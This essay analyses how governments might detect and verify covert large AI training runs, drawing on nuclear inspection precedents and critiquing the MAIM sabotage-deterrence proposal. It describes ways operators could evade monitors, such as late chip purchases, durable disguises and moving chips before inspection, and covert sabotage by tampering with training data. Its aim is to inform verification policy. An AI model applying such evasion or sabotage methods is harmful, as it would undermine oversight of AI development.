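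Suppose one expert thought there was an 11% chance that one of the 1,000 sites was hosting a covert run, and another thought the chance was 61%. After the classifier's alarm and an independent sighting of guards and a fence at a site, the first expert would put the probability that the site was hosting the run at about 8%, and the second at about 32%. The inspection threshold in the example is 17%, so only the second would favor an inspection, even if they agreed on every piece of evidence.

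Experts may also seem to agree because they have read the same papers or heard one another's answers. Asking them separately before any discussion helps with the second problem but not the first. Experts get very little feedback, since nobody can tell them how many covert runs they failed to predict. A monitor should therefore do the calculation with several base rates and see whether the decision changes.

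### How long a covert project might stay hidden

The operator of a covert run cares less about how accurate detection is at any one moment than about the chance of staying hidden until the run is finished. If the chance of detection each month is h, and the months are independent, the chance of staying hidden for n months is (1 − h)^n.

Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance each month of finding a site with 10,000 H100s, and a 2% chance of finding one with 1,000. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about a month on the larger cluster and nine and a half months on the smaller one. The chance of detection during the run would be 20% for the large cluster and about 17% for the small one, because the longer run offsets most of the advantage of being harder to find. Detection could be more likely during construction than during either run. If construction takes a year and the chance of detection is 5% each month,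 there is a 46% chance that somebody finds the site before the run begins.

Repeated checks may help less than the formula implies, because a good disguise can work every time. With a 20% chance of detection each month, a project would have a 93% chance of being found within a year. But if 40% of operators had a disguise that always defeated the check, that chance would fall to 56%, and further checks could not raise it above 60%.

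Sicherhan's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* describes a model for a similar problem, detecting insider theft of nuclear material after it has happened. The model, from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the United States, takes account of how a thief might cover up the loss. For each type of thief and each kind of check, such as an inventory, assessors supply two probabilities, and the model calculates the chance of detection over repeated checks. A version for AI training runs could likewise treat a state and a small company separately. The accuracy of its results would depend on the assessors' estimates.

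Hermans, Hamers and colleagues (2018) study which parts of a secret project a defender should watch, using nuclear weapons development as their detailed example. They model this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The side hiding the project does best by starting each activity as late as possible, which leaves the defender less time to respond. The defender must weigh how easy an activity is to detect against how much time its discovery would leave for a response.

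A covert AI operator could follow the same strategy by buying chips only when the building was almost ready. It would have to order large transformers much earlier because they take a long time to deliver. This makes transformer orders more useful for warning than one would expect from their weak likelihood ratio, at least if the monitor can combine them with a more specific indicator.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) offers a formula for the risk that secret nuclear programmes escape discovery over a period T:

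R(T) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt, from 0 to T

Here λ(t) is the rate at which states attempt to build a weapon secretly, and Pr(D_t) is the chance of detecting an attempt at time t. That chance depends on an index that compares technologies useful for building weapons with those useful for detecting them. The article sets the formula to match a nuclear safeguards goal of detecting about 90% of undeclared enrichment.

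R is the expected number of undetected attempts, although the article calls it a probability. If states made one attempt every 20 years on average and inspectors detected 90% of them, R would be 0.1 over 20 years. At 50% detection, it would be 0.5. With one attempt every five years and 50% detection, it would be 2, which is impossible for a probability. The article also says that detection is 50% likely when the index is 0.5, but its formula gives 55% at 0.5 and 50% at zero.

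A more serious problem is that 90% is a goal for inspectors, which is weak evidence of how often they would find an undeclared site. The formula also gives no estimate of how long detection takes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* finds that uncertainty about detection grows when AI steadily improves weapons-building technologies but detection improves only in occasional steps. Covert AI training could follow a similar pattern, because algorithms improve continuously while monitors wait years for new sensors or inspection rights.

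AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2040* roughly estimates that a covert AI project in that scenario would have less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to succeed, and concludes that a state would not find it worth trying.

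That figure combines the chance that a project stays hidden with the chance that it progresses fast enough, so it gives little idea of how often a monitor would find the project. A project with a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of progressing fast enough would succeed 9% of the time, but so would one with the percentages reversed. The figure also depends on the scenario's strict controls, most of which do not exist.

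A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objects that China might gain from joining the agreement and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. If so, a low chance of success would deter less cheating than the scenario assumes. If deterrence does work, the base rate of covert runs will fall and an even larger share of alarms will be false, so a monitor that prevents almost every violation could still raise only false alarms.

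## How an alarm is checked

When nearly every alarm is false, a monitor must be able to clear innocent sites as well as confirm violations. No government has publicly checked an alarm about a covert AI training run, but several have checked alarms about secret nuclear work. The alarms at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, near Novaya Zemlya in Russia and in Iraq before 2003 were false. Iraq did have a nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and foreign governments badly underestimated it.

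### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually end its nuclear weapons programme. By 1998, American officials suspected that it was breaking this promise at an underground site at Kumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the signs. Satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines since 1989, and the military crew that built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there. The piles of excavated soil suggested enough space for a reactor, and the nearby dams and pipeline could have supplied its cooling water. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would soon produce plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

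North Korea denied that the site was nuclear but would not admit Americans on acceptable terms, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported in November 1998. It reportedly asked for $300 million. In March 1999, after four rounds of talks, the governments agreed on a visit. Washington insisted that it would not pay for access, but it promised an agricultural project. NTI reports that North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million. The suspicion also threatened the Agreed Framework. Some members of Congress wanted to stop the fuel oil the United States was supplying under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*.

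Fourteen Americans reached the site on 20 May. Over three days they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, following a route they had largely chosen themselves. They found almost nothing but bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In the official statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the American government concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present". The tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, but substantial modifications could have changed that. The visit did not establish why North Korea had dug them. NTI's summary, that inspectors found the site was not nuclear-related, goes further than the American government did.

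Reporters asked whether North Korea might have emptied the site during the months of talks. In the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999), the spokesman answered that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would arrive, and that the United States had other ways of watching the site. He also argued that the right to return would discourage North Korea from converting the tunnels later. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team had visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged.

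That answer is convincing for a reactor, but a similar delay would be far too long in a search for a training run. Six months passed between the refusal in November and the first visit, enough time for 10,000 H100s to complete six training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) a year earlier. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts at first told senior officials the tremor was a nuclear explosion. When American officials asked Russia whether it had broken its promise, Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

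Seismologists had most of the answer within days. The treaty's prototype data center had located the tremor automatically in about an hour. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, explained in *Nature* why it had to be an earthquake. It came from beneath about 400 metres of water in the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, and a nuclear test there would have needed a vast drilling operation.

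They also compared the tremor with a Soviet nuclear test recorded at the same station in Finland. Earthquakes and explosions send out P waves, which compress the rock, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side. The gap between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. The gap for the tremor was about eight seconds longer than for the test, which fits a source roughly 80 kilometres farther away. The P waves were also weak compared with the S waves, which is typical of earthquakes. An aftershock followed about four hours later, but any aftershock from a small nuclear explosion there would have been too faint to detect.

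Officials took much longer to accept this. In late September some still called the tremor "unresolved". On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA announced that an expert panel had found it was almost certainly not nuclear. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) did not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a newspaper report from that October, says some officials and independent scientists blamed the delay partly on reluctance to admit a mistake.

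The first judgment had some basis. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on the island that month, which seemed to corroborate the tremor, but the experiments and the tremor were apparently unconnected. An AI monitor could make the same mistake if a suspected data center's power use rose in the same week that a shipment of chips went missing.

The error harmed relations with Russia and let critics of the CTBT argue that nobody could verify the treaty, just as President Clinton was asking the Senate to approve it. Richards and Kim thought the episode showed the opposite, since seismologists had correctly identified a very small event even though the treaty's nearest station was out of service. The Finnish station was not part of the treaty network, so data from outside an official monitoring system can settle an alarm if officials are willing to use it.

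### Iraq, where a miss led to a false alarm

In November 1990, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War in early 1991, they learned that Iraq did have such a programme, had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium, and was much closer to a weapon than they had thought, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

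IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s, but mainly to check the nuclear material it had declared. Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that this approach left enough loopholes for a secret programme to escape detection for a decade. An AI agreement that checked only declared training runs would leave a similar loophole, because an operator could do forbidden work alongside permitted work.

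Defeat in the war exposed the programme because it forced Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, there had previously been press speculation but no hard information, and the early leads came from national governments. In September and October 1991, inspectors found a large cache of documents describing much of the programme. FAS reports that Iraqi officials seized most of it back for about six hours and later said they had removed some of the papers. Without the invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed, the failure to detect the programme might have allowed Iraq to build a nuclear bomb.

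Eleven years later, the memory of that miss contributed to a false alarm. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could have been used in centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. They had the same material and exact dimensions as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the explanation as a cover story.

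The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had reversed the burden of proof. Because Iraq had hidden a programme before 1991, some of them treated evidence against a new one as evidence of better concealment. This was a mistake in probability as well as in judgment, because if finding a centrifuge would have raised the probability of a programme, a proper search that found none had to lower it, at least slightly.

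By then, inspectors were searching properly. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 inspections at 148 locations between late November 2002 and 17 March 2003, almost all without warning. Iraq opened every site the inspectors asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. The inspectors copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and purchasing departments, and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. They also established that documents describing a uranium sale from Niger were forged.

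Interviews went less well. At first, Iraqi scientists refused to talk without an official observer. Later they agreed to see inspectors alone but wanted the conversations taped, and in the end only two spoke privately without a tape.

The IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but said it had not had time to finish its review. The United States and its allies invaded three days after the inspections stopped. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The war killed more than 100,000 people. The nuclear claim was only one argument for the war, but inspectors had the right answer on it within four months, and the government that raised the alarm did not accept it.

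The WMD Commission blamed analysts for failing to tell policymakers how weak the evidence against Iraq was, not for suspecting Iraq, given its record. If a government goes to war believing the probability is 95% when it is 60%, no inspector can correct that error unless somebody asks how the figure was reached.

### Three inspections or seven

The IAEA acknowledged in 1997 that no search of a whole country for easily hidden objects could remove all doubt, and that how much doubt to accept was a policy decision. In 1963, the American and Soviet governments had disagreed about how much was acceptable.

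When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the source of suspicious signals. An American participant recalls in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that his side would accept no plan without such visits. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer, claiming that the West wanted to send spies. By February 1963, according to a chronology in TIME, the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would consider two or three.

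War on the Rocks describes each figure as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of an official history, notes that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits they needed.

A simple example shows how much the four extra visits might have helped. Suppose that 20 signals a year remained unexplained, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors chose which signals to investigate at random. Three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If five of the 20 signals were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60% with three visits and 92% with seven. Whether three visits were enough therefore depended partly on how many tests a cheat would need to gain a useful advantage.

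A fixed inspection quota would suit AI less well, because a violator might need only one covert run. If an agreement allowed only seven inspections a year and the monitor had 20 equally suspicious sites, a covert run at one of them would probably escape inspection.

The two governments never agreed on a number of inspections. On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The resulting treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them without visits, but underground tests continued for decades.

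### A sequence for AI

Checks under an AI agreement could start out cheap and discreet, and become more intrusive as long as suspicion remained strong enough to justify it. Most of these steps have precedents.

| Step | Precedent | What AI monitoring still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Further remote collection | Satellites and seismic stations watching nuclear sites | A way to tell small clusters from ordinary buildings |
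| Confidential query | The Chemical Weapons Convention and the CTBT, which set deadlines for answers | A duty to answer |
| Disclosure of records | IAEA reviews of Iraqi purchases and contracts | Reliable records of what each chip has done |
| Interviews | The Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspections in Iraq | Protection for staff who tell the truth |
| Challenge inspection | The Chemical Weapons Convention | A right of entry, and a way to examine computers without copying their secrets |
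| Monitoring of the chips found | IAEA seals, tags and cameras | Sensors and network equipment that both sides trust |

The monitor first collects evidence remotely, because it can do so without the suspected operator knowing. It can order new satellite images, check chip serial numbers with the manufacturer and ask other governments for customs data. But remote evidence may not be enough. The IAEA kept studying satellite images of Iraq during its four-year absence, and afterwards said they had been no substitute for visits.

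If the monitor asks confidentially, an innocent state can explain itself without being publicly accused, and the monitor can drop its suspicion without embarrassment. A bare denial is worth very little, but investigators can check a detailed answer, as the IAEA did with Iraq's account of its rockets. If the operator says its chips serve a particular customer, the monitor can ask for the contract and compare it with the customer's accounts.

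A query also warns a guilty operator, who may move the chips or delete records. The monitor should get fresh images of the site before sending the query, use the query to ask the operator to preserve its logs, and keep watching the site afterwards. If trucks then left the site at night, that would itself be evidence.

Interviews and records work best together. An engineer who says that a cluster ran a weather model in March can describe the software and the faults that interrupted it, and the logs should match that account. Interviews can be useful even under imperfect conditions. The IAEA reported that most of its interviews in Iraq significantly helped it understand the country's nuclear capabilities, even though observers were present and the interviews were taped.

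Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in other ways. No member is known to have used this right in the convention's first quarter-century, probably in part because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) also provides for inspections but has not entered into force.

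These procedures are too slow for some training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days to answer a query, and inspectors may then wait about five days between giving notice and entering the site. Those 15 days are about half the time that 10,000 H100s would need for a 10^25 FLOP run. A cluster of 100,000 could finish the run before inspectors entered. The CTBT's 48-hour deadline for answering queries would suit AI training better. If the monitor thinks a run is already under way, it may have to send the query and demand the inspection on the same day.

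Refusing an inspection is suspicious, but it does not prove guilt. North Korea refused entry to Kumchang-ri for months, and the tunnels turned out to be empty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation itself, so that the monitor would not have to prove what was inside the site.

### What inspectors can conclude from an empty or civilian site

An empty building proves that no chips are there on the day of the visit. The more easily someone could have removed them, the less it shows about the previous month. Bare rock at Kumchang-ri was good evidence that there had been no reactor, because nobody could have installed one and then removed every trace. A hall with working cooling, heavy power cables and vacant racks would be much less reassuring. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes, and about a dozen trucks could carry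 them away. Chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors can collect years later.

Civilian work is even harder to interpret. Inspectors who find a cluster processing customers' queries know what it is doing now, but the operator could have paused a training run the night before and could resume it after they leave.

The value of a clean inspection therefore depends heavily on how much warning the operator gets. In the earlier example of a satellite classifier, a flagged site with guards and a double fence had a 43% chance of hosting a covert run if those signs were independent. Suppose inspectors find nothing wrong at 95% of innocent sites. If they arrive without warning and find nothing wrong at only 5% of guilty sites, a clean result reduces the probability to about 4%. If the operator has two weeks to prepare and half of guilty sites pass, a clean result reduces it only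 to about 29%, which would still justify another visit under the costs in that example.

If an agreement required operators to declare their chips, undeclared chips would break it whatever they were computing. This is a good reason to include such a rule, because inspectors can count chips in an afternoon but may never be able to reconstruct what the chips were used for earlier.

### Layers of checks and when they could be ready

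Once inspectors have found the chips, monitoring could replace repeated visits. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Three involve people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The researchers expect each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own. Satellite images and public information would supplement the six layers.

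The layers are at very different stages of development. The three based on people need little new technology, but they depend on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security features inside chips could leave the smallest margin of error, but chips that lack them may need replacing, and the inspected state may not trust the supplier. Interception devices and sensors could work with existing chips, but they still need to be designed, built and tested, and both sides must be satisfied that they contain no hidden functions.

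Redundancy is valuable only if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers independently missed 30% of violations, all six together would miss fewer than one in a thousand, and the three available soonest would together miss about 3%. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at once and would be hard for an intelligence agency to penetrate, so those three together could miss much closer to 30%.

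In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on the computations inside data centers are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort, or perhaps after only a few. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, their answer is "no" today and "maybe" after the same five years. These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that states will use AI for secret work that an agreement must still cover.

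Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024 about verifying agreements at short notice. The difference is smaller than it looks, because counting chips or keeping them switched off is much easier than proving which program they ran. An agreement reached next year would probably have to rely on the simpler checks. Harack et al. and Baker et al. both conclude that the harder checks are achievable, but their agreement is only modest evidence, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports and neither describes a working system.

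### Assurance and secrecy

In August 2026, War on the Rocks published an article arguing that better technology may not resolve the conflict between checking an agreement and protecting secrets. The article considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow managed access when evidence suggested a violation. To check a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could reveal how quickly a state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

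Hiding these details leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more access. Better analysis worsens both sides of the problem. Software that detects a forbidden run from power readings may also reveal a company's development schedule, and a rival can store today's readings to analyze when it has better software. The article builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

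The article proposes a requirement called "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is unproven that this can work against a state.

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that needs purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust to run private computations. Baker and colleagues describe a related check in which the operator would keep records of its work, and physically secured chips would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched. The monitor could receive only a pass or a fail. If 1% of the recorded segments were false, repeating 300 segments chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one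 false one.

That check cannot find work the operator left out of the records. To detect such work, Baker and colleagues would estimate the cluster's total computation from power meters and other sensors, and compare it with the declared total. For 10,000 H100s running for a month, a 10% error in this estimate is about 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to hide a whole run at the strictest proposed limit, but only a thousandth of the most permissive limits.

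These designs weaken the War on the Rocks argument as it applies to routine monitoring. A monthly pass-or-fail report reveals almost nothing about a model's design. Reports issued only after large jobs could reveal the timing of a developer's work, but a fixed schedule would avoid that. More assurance also does not always require giving up more secrecy. The Finnish seismometer helped clear Russia without exposing anything at its test site, and counting chips as they leave a factory reveals much less than examining them in use.

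The argument is much stronger once a check fails. The failure might come from a covert run, a faulty sensor or a program that gives slightly different results each time, and somebody has to look more closely to find out which. That closer look would end the operator's confidentiality, even if the operator were innocent. Confidential checks also can't detect a run in a building that has no monitoring equipment.

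Secret government sites would be the hardest to clear. A codebreaking center might have guards, false ownership papers and thousands of undeclared chips, and its government could have a legitimate reason to keep foreign inspectors out. Under managed access, inspectors might be able to count the chips and measure the power supply, which could show that the site was too small for a forbidden run. If the site was large enough, they would need to know what the chips had been computing, and the government would want to keep that secret.

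## Acting on an alarm that cannot be settled

Sometimes inspectors cannot enter a suspected site, or they enter and still cannot tell what its chips have been computing. A government then has to choose a response without knowing whether a covert run exists. One widely discussed proposal for dealing with a dangerous rival project relies on the threat of sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being devastated in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

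### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first and kept control might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control might endanger everyone. Rivals would feel threatened either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals already have the means, because large data centers are hard to protect and spies can easily get into AI companies. If every government expects sabotage, none should find an open bid for dominance worthwhile.

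The possible actions escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

MAIM's proponents present it both as a description of how great powers already relate to each other and as an arrangement worth strengthening. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats these as separate claims, a useful distinction because the description could be right and the recommendation still dangerous.

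MAIM requires observers to know not just whether a covert run exists, but also what the project is for, how close it is to success and which attack would stop it. The project's own government also has to know that its rival is ready to act. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief would have the same effect as a correct one.

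"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that observers can learn enough for MAIM to work. It claims that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, and that a spy could penetrate most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The first claim is too strong for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, though more reasonable for the enormous projects the paper mainly considers. The second may well be true, but the paper also urges AI companies to protect their models much better against theft. If they did, rivals would lose some of the visibility that MAIM depends on.

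### Telling a dangerous project from a chatbot

The most specific danger sign in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade of research in a year.

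A fleet of AI systems doing research could be harder to recognise from outside than an ordinary training run, because it spends much of its time running finished models, as a chatbot service does. A company whose engineers rely on AI agents would produce similar readings. The important difference is whether people still direct the research, which an employee would know but a power meter cannot measure.

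Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurement that distinguishes a data center running a recursion from one running a consumer service. They expect governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody disables a data center that is only serving customers. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. That precedent is not encouraging, since the United States and Russia have both left the treaty.

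They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and commands and report only whether it complied, though they call this idea speculative. To limit the damage if deterrence failed, governments could build data centers far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and set up joint off-switches.

### Arnold's case against relying on observation

Arnold doubts that observers could see enough for MAIM to work, partly because chips may be a poor measure of progress. In his example for AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. They activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

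A more accurate chip count would not prevent this mistake, because both projects need a lot of chips. Analysts would learn more from where the chips went and who had agreed to pay for them. A cloud service might spread them across many cities and sign up hospitals and universities as customers, while a training project would probably have them closely connected. But the government could still set aside part of a cloud service for training.

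Arnold's second concern is speed. A breakthrough might come before spies can obtain information, analysts can interpret it and leaders can decide. He mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time.

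A few months may not be enough time to recognize a false alarm. If recursive self-improvement took four months and a rival noticed it halfway through, about 60 days would remain. American officials took 80 days to accept that the tremor near Novaya Zemlya was not a nuclear test, even with unusually good scientific evidence. A government with only 60 days might act on a similar mistake before anyone had corrected it.

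The deadline also matters to Arnold's argument that MAIM creates pressure to strike first. Each side may expect its rival to attack once the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. This reasoning is strongest when striking first would prevent the rival's attack, as destroying its nuclear missiles on the ground might. Wrecking a data center would leave the rival's hackers and missiles intact, so it would be a poor way to avoid sabotage.

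Leaders have a better reason to hurry if they fear the finished model, because attacking the data center may achieve little once the owner has copied the weights. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a site hosts a dangerous run, and they expect conclusive evidence in six weeks. If the run could finish in four weeks, they may be too late to stop it if they wait for the evidence. They might then attack at 30%, when they would normally only investigate further.

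Espionage can itself cause an alarm. An intruder who can read a company's progress reports may also be able to steal its model or corrupt its training, and the company may not know which the intruder intends. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage and covert sabotage on different rungs of their ladder, but the same break-in could begin either. Arnold adds that a government trying to avoid sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. A rival that discovered the deception would probably trust even true reassurances less.

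Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step may look like the moment to act. A rival could also watch a project closely and still misjudge what its model could do in a war, an error that better detection of data centers would not correct.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

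### The defence of MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence. They argue that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare attacks on them even if MAIM had never been proposed. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war to being dominated. In their view, a state that threatens sabotage is defending itself against coercion by a rival seeking total dominance.

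They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make the fear go away. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make false alarms more harmful. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. While this remains true, a government with weak evidence has a strong reason to hesitate.

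Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a useful red line and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

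Both comparisons leave out detection. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, even if they disagreed about who did it. With a suspected AI project, the rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. Courts can apply a word like "reasonable" fairly because they hear evidence from both sides before punishing anyone.

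Wildeford and Delaney object that victims may not be able to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish an earlier attack. This is true of the sabotage itself, but the victim may still want revenge. If it blames the wrong country, one false alarm could start a conflict with a state that had raised no alarm.

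Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money to protect its project, which would slow it down. If it also refused to negotiate and continued despite milder sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. That inference is risky, because a company might fortify a data center against criminals or spies, and a government might refuse inspectors to protect other secrets.

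### How much detection deterrence needs

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which does not require certain detection. A simple calculation supports them. Let G be what a government gains if its covert project succeeds, L what it loses if a rival detects and sabotages the project, and d the chance of that happening. If the alternative is to do nothing at no cost, the project is a bad bet when:

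d > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection chance above 50% is enough. If the loss is ten times the gain, 10% is enough.

The threat of sabotage may not deter an operator, who could lose almost as much by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers' objection that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. The extra loss from being caught might then be only the time and money spent in the meantime. If that loss is a tenth of the possible gain, the chance of detection must exceed 91% to deter the state. Deterrence on weak evidence therefore needs a further penalty, such as losing access to foreign chips.

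False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that obeys may be sabotaged anyway. Suppose the gain from a successful covert project (G) and the loss from sabotage (L) are both 100, and a covert project has a 60% chance of being sabotaged. Its expected value is 40 − 60 = −20. If obeying carries no risk of sabotage, its value is 0, so the government should obey. But if a government that obeys still has a 30% chance of suffering the same sabotage by mistake, obeying is worth −30, and the covert project becomes the better choice.

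A high chance of mistaken sabotage is plausible if rivals act on every alarm, since a large country may have hundreds of data centers that could set off a false alarm. So deterrence can work without certainty, but only if sabotage is much more likely to hit the guilty than the innocent.

### Whether small steps limit the harm

Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with mild actions and escalating only if the rival continues. This should reduce the harm of a false alarm, particularly if each step gives the rival a chance to explain itself. Covert sabotage usually gives no such chance, because the rival does not know it has been accused.

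The proposal is also inconsistent about what sabotage should communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalation can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs, and because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. But if the rival's engineers blame the damage on faulty hardware, the rival does not receive the signal.

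A government could also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary faults as sabotage. Large training clusters often break down without anyone attacking them. If governments openly threatened sabotage, engineers might suspect that a foreign attack had caused an unusual run of faults, and their government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Small steps limit escalation only if both governments agree on which steps are small. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might see an attack on a data center's cooling system as a restrained warning, while the United States might see it as an attack on critical infrastructure.

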